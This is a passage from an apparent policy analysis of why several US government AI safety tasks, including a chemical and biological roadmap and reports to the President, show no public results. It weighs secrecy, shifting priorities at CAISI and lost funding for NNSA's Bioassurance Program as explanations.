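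Secrecy could explain why there is no public result for the NSA's cyber capability, the chemical and biological roadmap, the pilot project or the two reports to the President. Nobody outside the government knows whether the agencies completed these tasks, so it is too early to ask why they failed to.

**A change in priorities** is the explanation that best fits the public record, because it would affect some kinds of work more than others. Testing for national security risks continued and work on Chinese models grew, while the broad guidance on managing risk stalled. Shaw had expected this kind of tension because some conservatives thought Biden's policies focused too much on preventing harm and too little on encouraging adoption. But the evidence is circumstantial. CAISI kept writing technical guidance on other subjects, and no official has publicly explained why it left the earlier draft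 unfinished.

If the chemical and biological pilot never began, a lack of money may be another reason. NNSA's Bioassurance Program lost its funding under Biden and did not get it back under Trump, so both administrations may share the responsibility.
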